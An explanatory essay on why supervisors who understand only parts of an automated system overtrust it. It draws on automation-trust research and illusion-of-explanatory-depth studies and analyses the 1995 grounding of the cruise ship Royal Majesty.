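# Overtrust among supervisors who understand only parts of an automated system

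## What trust, reliance and understanding mean for a supervisor

Automated systems fly airliners, steer ships, keep cars in their lanes and write computer programs. In most of these settings, a person still supervises the system and must correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Supervisors include pilots, watch officers, drivers, programmers who check AI-written code, and regulators who decide whether a design may enter service. Few of them understand the whole system. They usually know some subsystems well (a subsystem is a component with its own function, such as a satellite receiver or the autothrottle that sets an aircraft's engine power) but know much less about how the subsystems affect one another. When does this partial knowledge make supervisors overestimate how well they understand the whole system? How does it change what they leave to the machine and when they intervene? Which training,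 displays or other measures help?

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers on automation distinguish between trust and reliance, which mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Someone who does not depend on the machine has no occasion to trust it. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as leaving the system in charge, accepting its output or checking it less often.

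Lee and See adopt a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Conversely, a supervisor with real doubts about a system may leave it running because other tasks take up all their attention. So if a crew left the autopilot on, an investigator can conclude that they relied on it, but has only weak evidence that they trusted it.

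The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. The review also uses the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the people left in it will perform. Lee and See add that people who misuse automation violate its critical assumptions inadvertently. This bears directly on partial knowledge, because those people may not know the assumptions exist. Writers on AI often use the term automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in severe cases even against contrary evidence.

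Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. On a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and a person's trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Calibration also applies to a supervisor's confidence in what they know. A supervisor who feels 90 per cent sure of each of a set of predictions is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of them come true.

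A single level of trust for a whole system is crude, so Lee and See also describe trust's resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely a person's trust follows changes in capability. A supervisor with poor resolution trusts a much worse system only slightly less. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts of the system or particular conditions. A person with high functional specificity has separate levels of trust for different functions and modes, while a person with low functional specificity has one level for everything. A mode is a setting in which the system follows a particular set of rules. Trust can also be specific in time, changing with conditions, as when a driver trusts cruise control much less in a bend than on a straight road. Lee and See list levels of detail from the system through functions and sub-functions to modes. They don't list connections between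 functions separately, though these are what a supervisor who has learned the parts is most likely not to know.

### Overestimating the system and overestimating oneself

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, how it does it and where it stops working. Huang, He and colleagues (2023) use the term similarly in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, for drivers' understanding of the functions, limitations and capabilities of the assistance systems in their cars.

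Supervisors can overestimate the system, which is overtrust, or overestimate the accuracy of their own mental model of it, and either error can occur without the other. A driver may admit to not understanding the cruise control but still trust it in fog because it has never failed. An engineer may greatly overestimate how well they understand a controller and distrust it because of a flaw it doesn't have.

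Still, supervisors who overestimate their own understanding can easily come to overestimate the system. Suppose a system has five limits and its supervisor knows of three. As long as the supervisor suspects there are more, odd behaviour is a reason to look for them. Once the supervisor believes there are only three, they stop looking and assume the system can handle every other situation. They then trust it too much in the situations where the two unknown limits apply, and they don't notice the problem because they do watch for the three limits they know. People seem prone to assume too early that they know all the limits. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the tendency to believe one can explain how something works in more detail than one can.

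Ordinary inference can also lead supervisors to overtrust a system. People who watch a system perform draw conclusions about the mechanism inside it, as Lee and See point out, and people who think they know the mechanism use it to estimate performance. Each inference is reasonable on its own, but together they can lead a supervisor to feel, after a run of good days, that they understand the system, and then to expect it to perform well in conditions they have never seen.

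Some evidence from driving fits this. Huang and colleagues cite a survey by Dickie and Boyle, in which drivers who were unaware or unsure of the limits of adaptive cruise control (it holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead) were more willing to use it in situations beyond its capabilities. But this group includes unsure drivers, who knew their understanding was incomplete, and only the unaware drivers can have overestimated their understanding. Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research in which people who lack knowledge of a technology may fear and reject it, while a little familiarity can make them overconfident in what it can do. If that holds for supervisors, a short course could leave some of them worse calibrated than no course.

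### Why knowing the parts is not knowing the whole

A course that teaches subsystems one at a time can cover all of them without covering how any two interact. A system with n subsystems has n(n−1)/2 pairs that may interact, which is 6 pairs for 4 subsystems, 45 for 10, and 190 for 20. Many of those pairs never affect each other in practice, so the formula gives only the maximum number of interacting pairs. It also leaves out effects that need three subsystems at once.

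An invented example gives a sense of the size of the problem. A supervisor watches a system with four subsystems and understands each of them with probability 0.9. The four make six pairings, and the supervisor understands each pairing with probability 0.5. Now something happens that involves two subsystems and the link between them. To predict what the system will do, the supervisor has to understand all three, and if the three are independent the chance of that is

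0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405,

or about 0.41. A supervisor who wonders "how well do I know this system?" and thinks of the parts will answer something near 0.9. Even one who remembers that the event needs two parts will say 0.81, which is twice the true figure.

The result is far below 0.9 even without assuming independence. People who know the parts well probably know the links better too, which would raise the result, but the chance of understanding all three cannot exceed the chance of understanding the link, 0.5. With these numbers, it also cannot fall below 0.3 (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 2).

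Experience may not close the gap either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 events involve only one subsystem and the other 2 involve a pair and its link. The supervisor then predicts 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.405, or about 0.89, of all events correctly. Someone who tracked these predictions would conclude that a confidence of 0.9 was almost perfectly calibrated, and on average it is. But for events that cross a link, 0.9 is more than twice the supervisor's actual accuracy, and those may well be the events that call for an intervention.

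Nobody knows such probabilities for real supervisors, but a study of airline pilots suggests how uneven understanding can be. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked pilots to explain short written accounts of automation surprises, events in which a system working as designed does something its supervisor did not expect. They analysed 178 questionnaires, with 89 answers to most of the scenarios. In the easiest scenario, an aircraft turned sharply towards the radio beam that marks the line of the runway and flew straight through it. A pilot steering by hand would face the same geometry, and 83 per cent of pilots gave only sound explanations.

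In another scenario, the crew entered a change of runway correctly, but the aircraft then held its heading. Approach procedures typically start from the runway, so a new runway can leave a gap in the stored route, and a flight computer that cannot close the gap may continue on the last good heading. No gap arises if the crew makes the change before a point that both approaches share. The same entry therefore works on some occasions but not others, and the pilot cannot easily see why from the cockpit. Only 29 per cent gave consistently sound explanations of this behaviour, and 21 per cent did so for a descent in which the aircraft missed its required heights.

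These pilots generally reported knowing a moderate or large amount about aircraft automation, and fewer than 5 per cent reported knowing a small or very small amount. Captains had on average more than four times the flight hours of first officers and rated the flight management system as more understandable, but they explained the surprises no better. This looks a lot like people overestimating their own mental models, but it does not prove it. Mauro and colleagues asked for a general rating of knowledge and did not compare it with confidence in each answer, and their instructions warned that a scenario might not apply to the type of aircraft the pilot currently flew. They also attribute the differences to the automation's complexity, which is a broader idea than hidden links, though the two tend to occur together. One result hints that good understanding includes a sense of how much there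 is to understand. In the descent scenario, pilots who rated the flight management system as more complex were more likely to explain the event well, as were those who rated it more predictable.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), written mainly about industrial plants, explains why thousands of hours of experience might not help. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something abnormal happens. But working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on the results, and an operator who merely watches gets little of either. Good automation makes this practice even rarer, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

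### Rival explanations

Partial understanding is only one possible explanation when a supervisor fails to intervene. Five other explanations fit many of the same facts and need to be considered in each case.

Complacency after long reliability is the hardest condition to distinguish from overtrust caused by partial understanding. A complacent supervisor may know the limit but has stopped looking for it because nothing ever went wrong. Bainbridge holds that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. The difference is whether the supervisor could have stated the limit if asked beforehand. Complacency in this sense is a response to the system's record, and a supervisor's temperament predicts it poorly. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4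 per cent of the failures of a system whose reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers.

Workload may also explain an error if the supervisor understands the system but is busy with something else. In that case, reducing the workload should remove the error, whereas an error caused by a faulty mental model should remain. Fatigue degrades work that people fully understand as well as work they don't, so errors caused by fatigue should depend more on the time of day and the length of the shift than on the boundaries between subsystems.

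Even a supervisor with a complete mental model of a system can fail if a poor display does not make the system's current state clear. Parasuraman and Riley list the visibility of state indicators among the factors that affect monitoring. Poor displays are thus an alternative explanation to gaps in understanding, but the two are not fully separate. People learn a system largely from what it shows them, so a poor display can later cause a poor mental model.

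The last is information that a manufacturer or employer withheld. Supervisors who weren't given it do lack knowledge, but they may have judged their own understanding sensibly on the evidence they had. The remedy is to disclose the information rather than teach supervisors to doubt themselves.

Several of these explanations can apply at once, for example when a tired officer is working with a bad screen. The evidence for partial understanding is strongest when the supervisor was rested, had time, could see the state of the system and had access to the relevant facts, but still expected the wrong thing. An accident report can describe in detail what one crew saw and did, but it can't show what a better-informed crew would have done in the same event. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, the search for causes also tends to stop at the nearest people who "could have acted differently".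 An experiment can isolate the effect of knowledge by varying what supervisors know while keeping workload and displays the same, but the stakes are usually lower and the participants have usually spent much less time with the system than real supervisors have.

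## Why people overestimate how well they know a device

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Over twelve studies, they asked people how well they understood various things, mostly everyday devices such as zippers, can openers and flush toilets. The studies did not involve supervision, but a person who can name the parts of a zipper or an autopilot may not know how those parts connect, and a zipper is much easier to study.

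### Rating, explaining and rating again

Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that the training example was a crossbow, with pictures and sample explanations to show what deserves a 1, a 4 or a 7. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, and rated those four again. They also answered a diagnostic question about each mechanism and read an expert's explanation of it, rating their understanding again after each step.

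The written explanation had to cover connections as well as parts. A later version of the instructions required participants to describe "one continuous chain from start to finish" and say how each step causes the next. Someone explaining a zipper, for example, would need to say how the slider makes the teeth lock, as well as mention the slider and the teeth.

People rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain how it worked. In *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, Wilson and Marsh (2024) closely followed the original instructions with 74 undergraduates and twelve household devices, and the average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, also found the illusion for devices, in three studies with 607 participants in total. Other researchers have found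 it for political policies, economic questions and mental disorders, and have found a version of it for AI explanations.

Participants learned nothing new about the device from anyone else between the two ratings, so missing information can't explain the drop in ratings. No second task competed for their attention either. But the drop only shows that people changed their minds. The second rating may still be too high or too low, and finding out would require a test of what participants know.

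Rozenblit and Keil also found that people's ratings of their own knowledge dropped more for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, narratives such as movie plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Meyers (2024), in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, found the illusion for familiar movie plots but not for common procedures, so the contrast with procedures has held up better than the one with narratives. If this carries over to automation, supervisors may judge quite accurately whether they know how to switch a system on and set it up, but still overestimate how well they can predict what it will do next.

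### Where the confidence comes from

One proposed cause is that people mistake knowing a device's purpose, or how to use it, for knowing how it works. Rozenblit and Keil tested this by comparing devices with natural phenomena such as tides, which have no purpose to confuse with a mechanism. People overestimated their understanding of both. They did so somewhat more for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Rozenblit and Keil called the confusion a small factor.

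Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, found stronger support. They gave people true-or-false questions without telling them whether their answers were right. People who had answered questions about mechanisms then rated their understanding of devices lower than people who had answered questions about functions. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since "how does this work?" often just means "how do I use it?". Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, similarly object that first ratings in the original studies rest on a general understanding of the item. If so, ratings drop partly because participants are answering a different question the second time. The crossbow training should limit this problem, because it shows participants in advance what kind of understanding the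 scale refers to.

A second proposed cause is the visibility of a device's parts. People looking at a bicycle can work out much of how it works, and they may mistake this for knowledge they already had. In Studies 11 and 12, Rozenblit and Keil found that people gave higher first ratings to devices with a higher ratio of visible to hidden parts, and the correlation was strong.

This is the original paper's most direct evidence that familiarity with parts inflates confidence about the whole, but it does not establish that. The ratio describes which parts people can see, and they may not know those parts well. Devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so people may rate their understanding of a bicycle above that of a television because the bicycle really is easier to understand. However, Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion itself, and not just the first rating,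 is most robust for mechanisms in plain view, which simplicity alone would not predict.

To remove the difference in complexity, Zemla and Corral showed one group of students 41 whole devices and another group the same devices with their parts exposed, such as a car with the hood open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and every device except the spray bottle was rated higher when shown whole. That gap is larger than the drop Wilson and Marsh got from having people write explanations.

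Visible parts went with higher confidence in one study and lower confidence in the other. Both results make sense if people overestimate their knowledge when they can see some parts but not others. A stapler in pieces shows people parts they had never thought about and would have no reason to suspect from looking at an intact one. Neither study tested this explanation. The comparison of pictures also didn't measure what the students knew, so the group that saw the parts may have judged their knowledge more accurately or may only have felt less sure.

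People can also misunderstand a device when they can see all its parts. Zemla and Corral cite work by Lawson, who found that most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. These parts are familiar, but people were wrong about how they fit together.

The third cause Rozenblit and Keil propose is lack of practice. People seldom have to explain how a device works, so they seldom find out that they can't. They carry out procedures regularly, though, so a cook who has forgotten a step soon notices. Bainbridge similarly argues that operators build working knowledge through use and feedback. Watching can raise confidence without adding knowledge. In an experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane, which a professional pilot called "100% useless", became more confident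 that they could land one safely.

Later researchers added a social explanation, the community-of-knowledge hypothesis, which holds that people have trouble separating what they know from what others know. Wilson describes a study by Sloman and Rabb in which participants read about made-up phenomena. They rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the knowledge was accessible. Because the phenomena did not exist, the confidence can't have come from long experience of something that always worked. Such experience is harder to rule out as a cause with real devices, because most people's zippers and toilets work reliably, and the studies do not separate the effect of that reliability from the effect of seeing the parts.

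Depending on other people's knowledge is not a mistake in itself. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that scientists' understanding may be nearly as patchy as everyone else's, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on understanding they don't hold themselves. The mistake is to count that understanding as one's own, as a supervisor could do with the knowledge of the engineers who designed the system. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that search engines and AI will make this mistake more common as outside information becomes easier to get.

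Being in charge seems to have little effect on how much people overestimate their understanding of a device. Körner and colleagues manipulated or measured people's sense of power, on the theory that power encourages abstract thinking, which hides gaps in understanding. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Explaining one thing lowers confidence in others

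Ratings are usually thought to fall because explaining exposes specific gaps. For example, people try to explain how a zipper works, get stuck at the slider, and lower their rating for zippers. If this were the only cause, failing to explain a zipper should not affect their confidence about snow.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this in three preregistered experiments, meaning that they filed their plans before collecting data. Participants recruited online rated six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. The first experiment had 240 participants, six mechanical devices and no control group. The second, with 327 participants, added a group who explained nothing and instead typed out a description of a bedroom. It also told everyone before the first rating that "understanding" meant being able to give a full causal explanation.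 The third had 264 participants and replaced four of the devices with snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration. Average ratings fell by the following amounts on the seven-point scale:

| Experiment | The item explained | Items not explained | Control group, nothing explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2: six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural phenomena, economic issues | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

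Ratings of the unexplained items fell in every experiment. They also fell in the control groups, where people described a bedroom, which can't reveal gaps in their knowledge of zippers. Part of the classic drop is therefore not caused by explaining. People may treat being asked twice as a hint that their first answer was too high, or they may just have had more time to think.

Explaining a device lowered its own rating by 0.17 points more than the control group's drop in the second experiment and by 0.06 points more in the third, both very small effects. Ratings of unexplained items fell by 0.25 and 0.27 points more than the control group's. Regression to the mean, another explanation Wilson discusses, accounts for the result less well. It would pull very high ratings down and very low ones up, but it would not by itself lower the average of a group that started near the middle of the scale.

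These experiments have their own weaknesses. More people ended up in the control groups than in the explanation groups, which suggests that some dropped out when they had to write an explanation. Wilson also objects that participants re-rated all six items on one page, which encourages them to compare the items and adjust their ratings together. Meyers and colleagues reply that in the third experiment, people who explained speedometers then rated their understanding of speedometers higher but lowered their ratings for everything else, and the same happened with snow. A general urge to lower every rating would not produce that pattern.

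Wilson and Marsh asked for the second ratings one item at a time. Each participant explained six of the twelve devices, re-rating each one immediately, then re-rated the six they hadn't explained. Ratings fell for both sets, and fell further for the unexplained devices. The order may explain the difference, since the unexplained devices always came last, after participants had struggled through six explanations. The study also had no group that explained nothing, so some of both drops may come from rating twice.

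Explaining a device probably does reveal specific gaps in people's knowledge of it, as well as making them feel less knowledgeable in general. Wilson and Marsh counted the causal links in each explanation, defining a link as one part acting on another. People whose explanations contained fewer links lowered their ratings of the explained devices more, as did people who judged their explanations less complete. Neither measure predicted how far they lowered their ratings of the other devices. Meyers found something similar when he used ChatGPT to score explanations. The gap between how well people thought they understood an item and how well they explained it was related to the drop in their ratings, but only for the item they had explained. He concludes that when people fail to explain something, they notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also feel less knowledgeable about most other things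 for a while.

The broader effect looks fragile. When Meyers added common procedures to the list of items, the illusion disappeared for every item. But in an earlier unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson, people lowered their ratings of other items even after explaining how to boil an egg. Nobody has yet explained the difference.

### Asking supervisors to explain

Asking people to explain how a device works is easy and needs no confrontation, so it is an obvious exercise to try in training. But a general loss of confidence can leave people badly calibrated. The invented supervisor in the earlier example correctly predicts 90 per cent of events within one subsystem and about 41 per cent of events that cross a link, but feels 90 per cent sure of both. If an exercise lowers that confidence to 80 per cent for both, the supervisor becomes underconfident about the subsystems and is still about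 twice as confident as they should be about the links. A useful exercise would lower confidence mainly about the links.

The wording of the task may help reduce this overestimation. Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016) found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after reflecting on whether they could explain a device, though less than after writing the explanation out. According to The Psychologist, the instructions worked less well without the phrase "in a step-by-step, causally connected manner". Also asking people to estimate the number of steps did not help further. Thinking about how one step leads to the next therefore seems to explain part of the drop in ratings, although Meyers and colleagues suspect that rating twice could account for much of the effect of reflection.

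Another approach is to ask people what they don't know. *Known unknowns* reports a study in which people listed their thoughts while answering trivia questions and then judged how likely they were to be right. Those who thought more about missing evidence were less overconfident. A supervisor could similarly ask which of the system's limits they have not yet learned. However, trivia questions have no connected parts, so the result supports the general habit of considering what one doesn't know more than any particular exercise about subsystems.

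A single exercise of any kind is unlikely to be enough. Wilson brought participants back after a week and found that at least part of the illusion remained, both for devices they had explained and for new ones. A second round of explaining lowered their ratings again, by more than the first had.

Lower confidence also does not necessarily change what people do. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported that explaining how policies work made people's political views more moderate, but Crawford and Ruscio (2021) failed to reproduce that result in three preregistered attempts. In an earlier study by Meyers and colleagues, participants who had failed to explain an economic issue shifted their views more towards a consensus of economists than towards an identical consensus among the public. The same happened after participants tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes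 off.

Deferring to economists may be sensible, but it could be dangerous for a supervisor to defer to an automated system in the same way. A supervisor who suddenly feels ignorant might check the system more closely, or might trust it over their own judgment and not intervene. The people in these experiments had no system to supervise and faced no consequences for rating their understanding of a zipper at 5. To learn how confidence affects reliance, researchers need to study people who are supervising a machine and can intervene.

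## The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, 1995

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty were supervising an automated system and could have taken over at any time. The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The weather was clear, and all the navigation equipment worked except one antenna cable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the events in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

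### The subsystems and the cable

A Raytheon GPS receiver used satellite signals to calculate the ship's position to within about 100 metres. It sent the position to an STN Atlas autopilot, which steered along a programmed route and corrected for wind and current. The same position determined where a map of the route appeared on the radar screen, so officers could see whether the radar echo of a real buoy fell on the map's mark for that buoy. A separate Loran-C receiver calculated the ship's position from the signals of radio stations on land. The autopilot could use either receiver but could not compare them, and the crew normally selected GPS.

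Raytheon designed the receiver before the satellite network was fully operational, so the receiver had a fallback mode called dead reckoning. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed since then. A ship that steers north at 14 knots (nautical miles per hour) for two hours should end up 28 nautical miles further north. On the Royal Majesty, the calculation left out the sideways push of wind and sea, so its error grew with time.

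About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable came loose. The signal returned briefly and then disappeared for good about 20 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning and gave four signs that it had done so:

- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm.
- It displayed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, for "solution", meaning it had no satellite position.
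- It changed a marker in its data from "valid" to "invalid".
- It closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read the marker. The autopilot therefore treated the estimated positions as satellite positions and stopped correcting for wind and current. The central console, where officers did most of their work, looked the same as before. The letters DR and SOL appeared only on the receiver, at the chart table behind the console. According to Lützhöft and Dekker's *On Your Watch* (2002), the letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, and the screen, which measured 7.5 by 9 centimetres, was behind a curtain.

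The two manufacturers made incompatible assumptions. Raytheon assumed that any device using its data would check the marker. STN Atlas assumed that a device identifying itself as GPS would send only satellite positions, and would send blanks, stop sending or repeat one position if it lost the satellites. The industry's data standard had no mode code for dead reckoning, and nobody told STN Atlas during the ship's construction that this receiver would fall back on it. Each company knew its own subsystem well but was wrong about how the two worked together, so partial knowledge can mislead manufacturers as well as supervisors. The NTSB still faulted STN Atlas, which claimed compatibility with the standard and could have made its autopilot read the marker. Pilots can face a similar problem when an autothrottle changes mode, as in the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214.

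### A drift of half a knot

The cable came loose at 12:52 and the ship grounded at 22:25 the next day, about 33.5 hours later. The average drift was therefore

17 miles ÷ 33.5 hours ≈ 0.51 knots.

The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots towards the west-south-west, which would account for nearly 11 of the 17 miles. Wind against the ship's high sides would have added to the drift. Together they pushed the ship almost at right angles to its course. Because the ship was travelling at 14 to 19 knots, this changed its path by only about 1.5 to 2 degrees, too little for anyone on the bridge to feel.

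To catch bad position data, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. A ship drifting at half a knot moves that far in about 13 minutes. But once the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed for the rest of the voyage and the alarm never sounded.

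### The officers' checks

The master required his officers to plot the ship's position every hour. All three watch officers read the position from the GPS receiver and marked it on a paper chart. The receiver's small screen also showed the letters DR and SOL, but all three testified that they had not seen them.

At 18:45 on the second day, the chief officer saw a radar echo about 7 miles away. He was expecting the BA buoy, which marked the southern entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and the echo matched the buoy's mark on the overlay. The echo probably came from the AR buoy, 15 miles west-south-west of the BA buoy. At the average rate of drift, the ship was by then also about 15 miles west-south-west of its route, so the AR buoy appeared on radar where he expected the BA buoy. The two buoys' lights flashed in different patterns, but the glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying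 the buoy by eye. When the master phoned at 19:30, the chief officer told him the ship had passed the BA buoy and did not mention that he had seen it only on radar.

The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar range from 12 miles to 6, which is normal practice near a coast. About half an hour later, a lookout reported a yellow light, and then both lookouts reported several high red lights. Nantucket had radio towers with red lights, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not generally visible from them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing else. When the master came to the bridge soon afterwards, nobody told him about the lights. He saw that the displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its route, and left.

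The next buoy, BB, never appeared. When the master phoned about it at 21:45, the second officer said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that the radar had perhaps missed the buoy. The master visited again at about 22:00, looked at the chart and the overlay, asked about the buoy again and got the same answer. A few minutes after he left, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer again acknowledged the report and took no action.

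At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered, and he switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### Checks with a shared source

The bridge seemed to have many ways of confirming the ship's position, but several of them depended on the same equipment:

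| Check | Source of information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly fixes on the chart | GPS receiver | Showed the ship on its route |
| Map overlay on the radar | GPS receiver | Showed the ship on its route |
| Autopilot's position alarm | Same compass and speed readings as the receiver | Stayed silent |
| First buoy | Radar for the echo, GPS receiver for the expected place | Matched by coincidence |
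| Loran-C | Radio stations on land | Officers did not check it systematically |
| Depth alarm | Depth sounder | Set to 0 metres, so it could not sound |
| Lookouts | Direct sight | Second officer did not act on their reports |

The chart and the overlay would have agreed whether the receiver was right or wrong, so their agreement was no evidence that the receiver was working. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer puts the chance of a receiver fault at 1 in 100. After thirty fixes on which the chart and overlay match, the officer's estimate should still be 1 in 100. If the officer instead checks the receiver against an independent one that always agrees with a sound receiver and disagrees with a faulty one 9 times out of 10, a single match should lower the estimate to about 1 in 1,000.

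The master's visits did not provide an independent check either, since he looked at the same chart and overlay and relied on what his officers told him. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the officers may have taken his visits as confirmation that all was well. Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, call the ship's redundancy "skin deep" and argue that each officer assumed the others were using different sources.

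The depth alarm was independent. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still on its harbour setting. Set to 3 metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

Loran-C could have exposed the error much earlier. The navigator compared it with GPS at about 12:30 on the first day and found their positions within about a mile of each other, but the cable had not yet come loose. The chief officer and second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed. Such a backup is useful only if someone knows the main system has failed, and comparing the two receivers was one of the best ways to find out.

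The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. His account is hard to believe. Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* puts the GPS error at 14 miles by 17:00, and the ship had drifted west-south-west. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

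Lützhöft and Dekker object that it is hard to judge a position error from two sets of numbers without plotting them. That may explain missing an error of a mile or two. But an error of 14 miles in that direction would have changed the longitude by about 17 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). The navigator expected the receivers to agree within about 500 metres near the US coast, so anyone looking for a discrepancy should have noticed it.

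### What the officers knew

The watch officers understood what DR and SOL meant and had seen the letters before. The ship's structure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes, which made the GPS position erratic, made the overlay jump and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. The crew called this "chopping" and learned by trial and error how to keep the overlay usable until the signal returned. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna, which largely solved the problem.

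The officers had learned from chopping that bad GPS data makes the map jump and sets off an alarm. That rule worked for an erratic signal but not for a complete loss, after which the position reported by the receiver moved smoothly on from the last good one. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know about this limitation of the alarm. Their experience of the receiver, the overlay and the alarm working together had given them a rule that was wrong for this rarer failure.

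None of the officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge, and their knowledge varied:

- The navigator had been aboard for about 11 months and trained new officers, including in how the systems interacted. The NTSB thought he was the only one who might have been fully proficient.
- The chief officer had stood bridge watches on the ship for 30 of the previous 36 months. He was the only one of the four who had been there for the manufacturer's introduction during sea trials.
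- The second officer had joined on 1 May and began standing watches alone after three weeks of on-the-job training.
- The master had read all the manuals, but the NTSB found no sign that he understood the navigation system any better than the watch officers.

The officers' training had no curriculum, checklist or exam, so nobody had measured what they knew, and later accounts disagree about it. The NTSB cites a lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning capability, while Lützhöft and Dekker maintain that the whole crew knew how the mode worked but never imagined a broken cable. Johnson and colleagues argue that the officers could recognise the mode but were poorly prepared for its possible causes and its consequences. This view fits the testimony best. The officers knew that the receiver had a dead-reckoning mode but probably did not know how it affected the autopilot's alarm.

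The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before his last. Workload might explain why nobody noticed the chirp during a busy departure, but not why nobody noticed the letters during the quiet day that followed.

Complacency and poor displays are much harder to separate from partial understanding. GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this might have convinced the officers they no longer needed two independent sources. They had often seen DR and SOL during chopping and may have learned to ignore them. They knew what the letters meant, so their failure to notice them suggests complacency or a poor display. Their reliance on the alarm is better evidence of partial understanding, because they probably did not know what it compared. But nobody asked how well they thought they understood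 the system, so the case is stronger evidence of overtrust than of overconfidence in their own knowledge.

### Overreliance, design and training

The NTSB determined that the probable causes of the grounding were the watch officers' overreliance on the automated system, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It also named inadequate international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors.

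It did not rank the four, and its findings give little basis for ranking them. It concluded that an external alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after departure, and that they could have avoided the grounding by following good watchkeeping practice near land. Either would probably have been enough to prevent the grounding. "Overreliance" also describes what the officers did without explaining why. The design explains much of their behavior, because it showed them a convincing map and almost no sign that the map's source had changed.

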